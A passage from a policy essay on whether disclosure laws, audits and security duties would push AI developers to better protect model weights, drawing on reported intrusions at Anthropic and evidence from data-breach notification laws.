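Earlier security failures at Anthropic also became public through journalists. Fortune (2026) revealed that Anthropic's Mythos model existed after finding details in a database the company had left open. In April, Bloomberg reported that members of an online forum were using a preview of Mythos without permission. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they had combined a contractor's credentials with information from a breach at another startup, Mercor. They were able to use the model but did not get a copy of its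 weights. They also showed Bloomberg how they did it. A spy would not do that, so press coverage is a poor guide to how often serious intrusions happen.

Anthropic's share price cannot show whether the Cathedral story worried investors. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a strong first day of trading three weeks after the story. But Anthropic and its banks set the offer price after the story broke, so that price already reflected whatever buyers thought of it. Even with earlier prices, the effect of the intrusion would be hard to isolate, because Anthropic filed its registration statement on the same day as the Post's report.

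### What each view predicts

On the deterrence view, developers will strengthen their security before a theft, and those with the most to lose from an announcement will do so most. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models for nearly all their revenue, so they should respond more than Alphabet or Meta. Incident reports under the state laws should have little effect even on this view, because the laws leave most thefts unreported. Listing on a stock exchange should matter more, because the SEC's rule requires companies to disclose a material theft even if it hurts nobody. A marked improvement in OpenAI's protection of its weights in the year around its listing would support the deterrence view, although money from the share sale could also explain it.

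Sceptics expect developers to keep protecting their weights about as well as competition already requires. If they are right, the frameworks should grow longer and vaguer as lawyers learn which phrases create liability. Researchers could test this by counting the promises that an outsider could check in each year's version of a developer's framework. If that number fell while the text grew, it would be good evidence for the sceptics' view, unless the developer had only moved outdated details out of the document.

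If the conditional view is right, the effect of disclosure would depend on who can check a developer's promises and punish it for breaking them. Developers would most carefully follow rules that leave clear records, such as requiring approval to copy model weights, and least carefully follow general commitments to good practice. The first enforcement case would also affect their behaviour more than the law's starting date. If California penalised one developer and the others then tightened the same practice, the threat of enforcement would be the likely reason.

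### What could make the laws work better

Those who favor mandated disclosure as a deterrent should want developers to report every theft of weights, as the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required. The evidence that this would deter lax security is indirect, because the state notification laws, after which identity theft fell and borrowing costs rose, cover personal data. A stronger argument for reporting, which does not depend on deterrence, is that legislators need to know how often thefts occur before they can judge whether to impose a security duty.

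A duty to report every theft would also give developers a financial reason not to look for thefts. In the example above, a developer that stopped looking would avoid an expected $100 million in reporting costs, although it would lose the chance to limit the damage from a theft. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep records of who accesses their weights, or by penalising late reports but not prompt ones. They could also require reports of near misses. Neither a theft-specific duty nor the enacted laws would have required a report on Cathedral, even though its route through suppliers' software might interest other developers.

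Outside audits fit the conditional view best because they give the audience a reason to believe what developers publish. None of the studies of notification laws or SEC rules tests an audit of security disclosures. The closest evidence is that investors did not measurably react to companies' unaudited descriptions of their security, but that does not show they would have reacted to audited ones. The Cathedral case suggests that an audit should include attempts to break in, since a reviewer who only read Anthropic's policies could have missed a weakness in its suppliers' software.

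The White House Accord may provide the first evidence, because six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The audits' value will depend on who sees the results. A company that chooses and pays its auditor and keeps the report private can ignore an unwelcome finding almost as easily as the organisations in the spam experiment ignored their private reports.

Standard measures would let readers compare developers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand. A law could require an assessor to state which level a developer had reached. Public comparison has the best experimental support of any of these additions, since the worst American spammers cut their spam by a third when anyone could look up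 their figures.

The comparison with spam is limited because ranking developers by how well they protect their weights would tell thieves which one to attack. A regulator could avoid this by publishing only whether each developer had reached a required level, after giving those that fell short time to improve. It would also need to use several measures of security, because a developer judged only on how quickly it patches software might neglect the risk that employees copy its weights. Hospitals, for example, bought encryption because their notification laws rewarded it, but their data losses did not fall.

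Those who do not expect disclosure alone to raise security investment have reason to prefer a security duty. Investment rose under the GDPR and NIS2, but both laws combine security duties with reporting requirements, so it is unclear how much the duties contributed. At hospitals, protections bought under pressure also worked less well than those bought voluntarily.

Defining a duty by the attackers a developer must withstand, as the EU's Code of Practice does, would avoid tying companies to one technology. Someone would still need to test whether the protections worked. If intruders keep getting in through software that suppliers make and run, as they did in the Cathedral and Mythos cases, part of the duty should fall on those suppliers.
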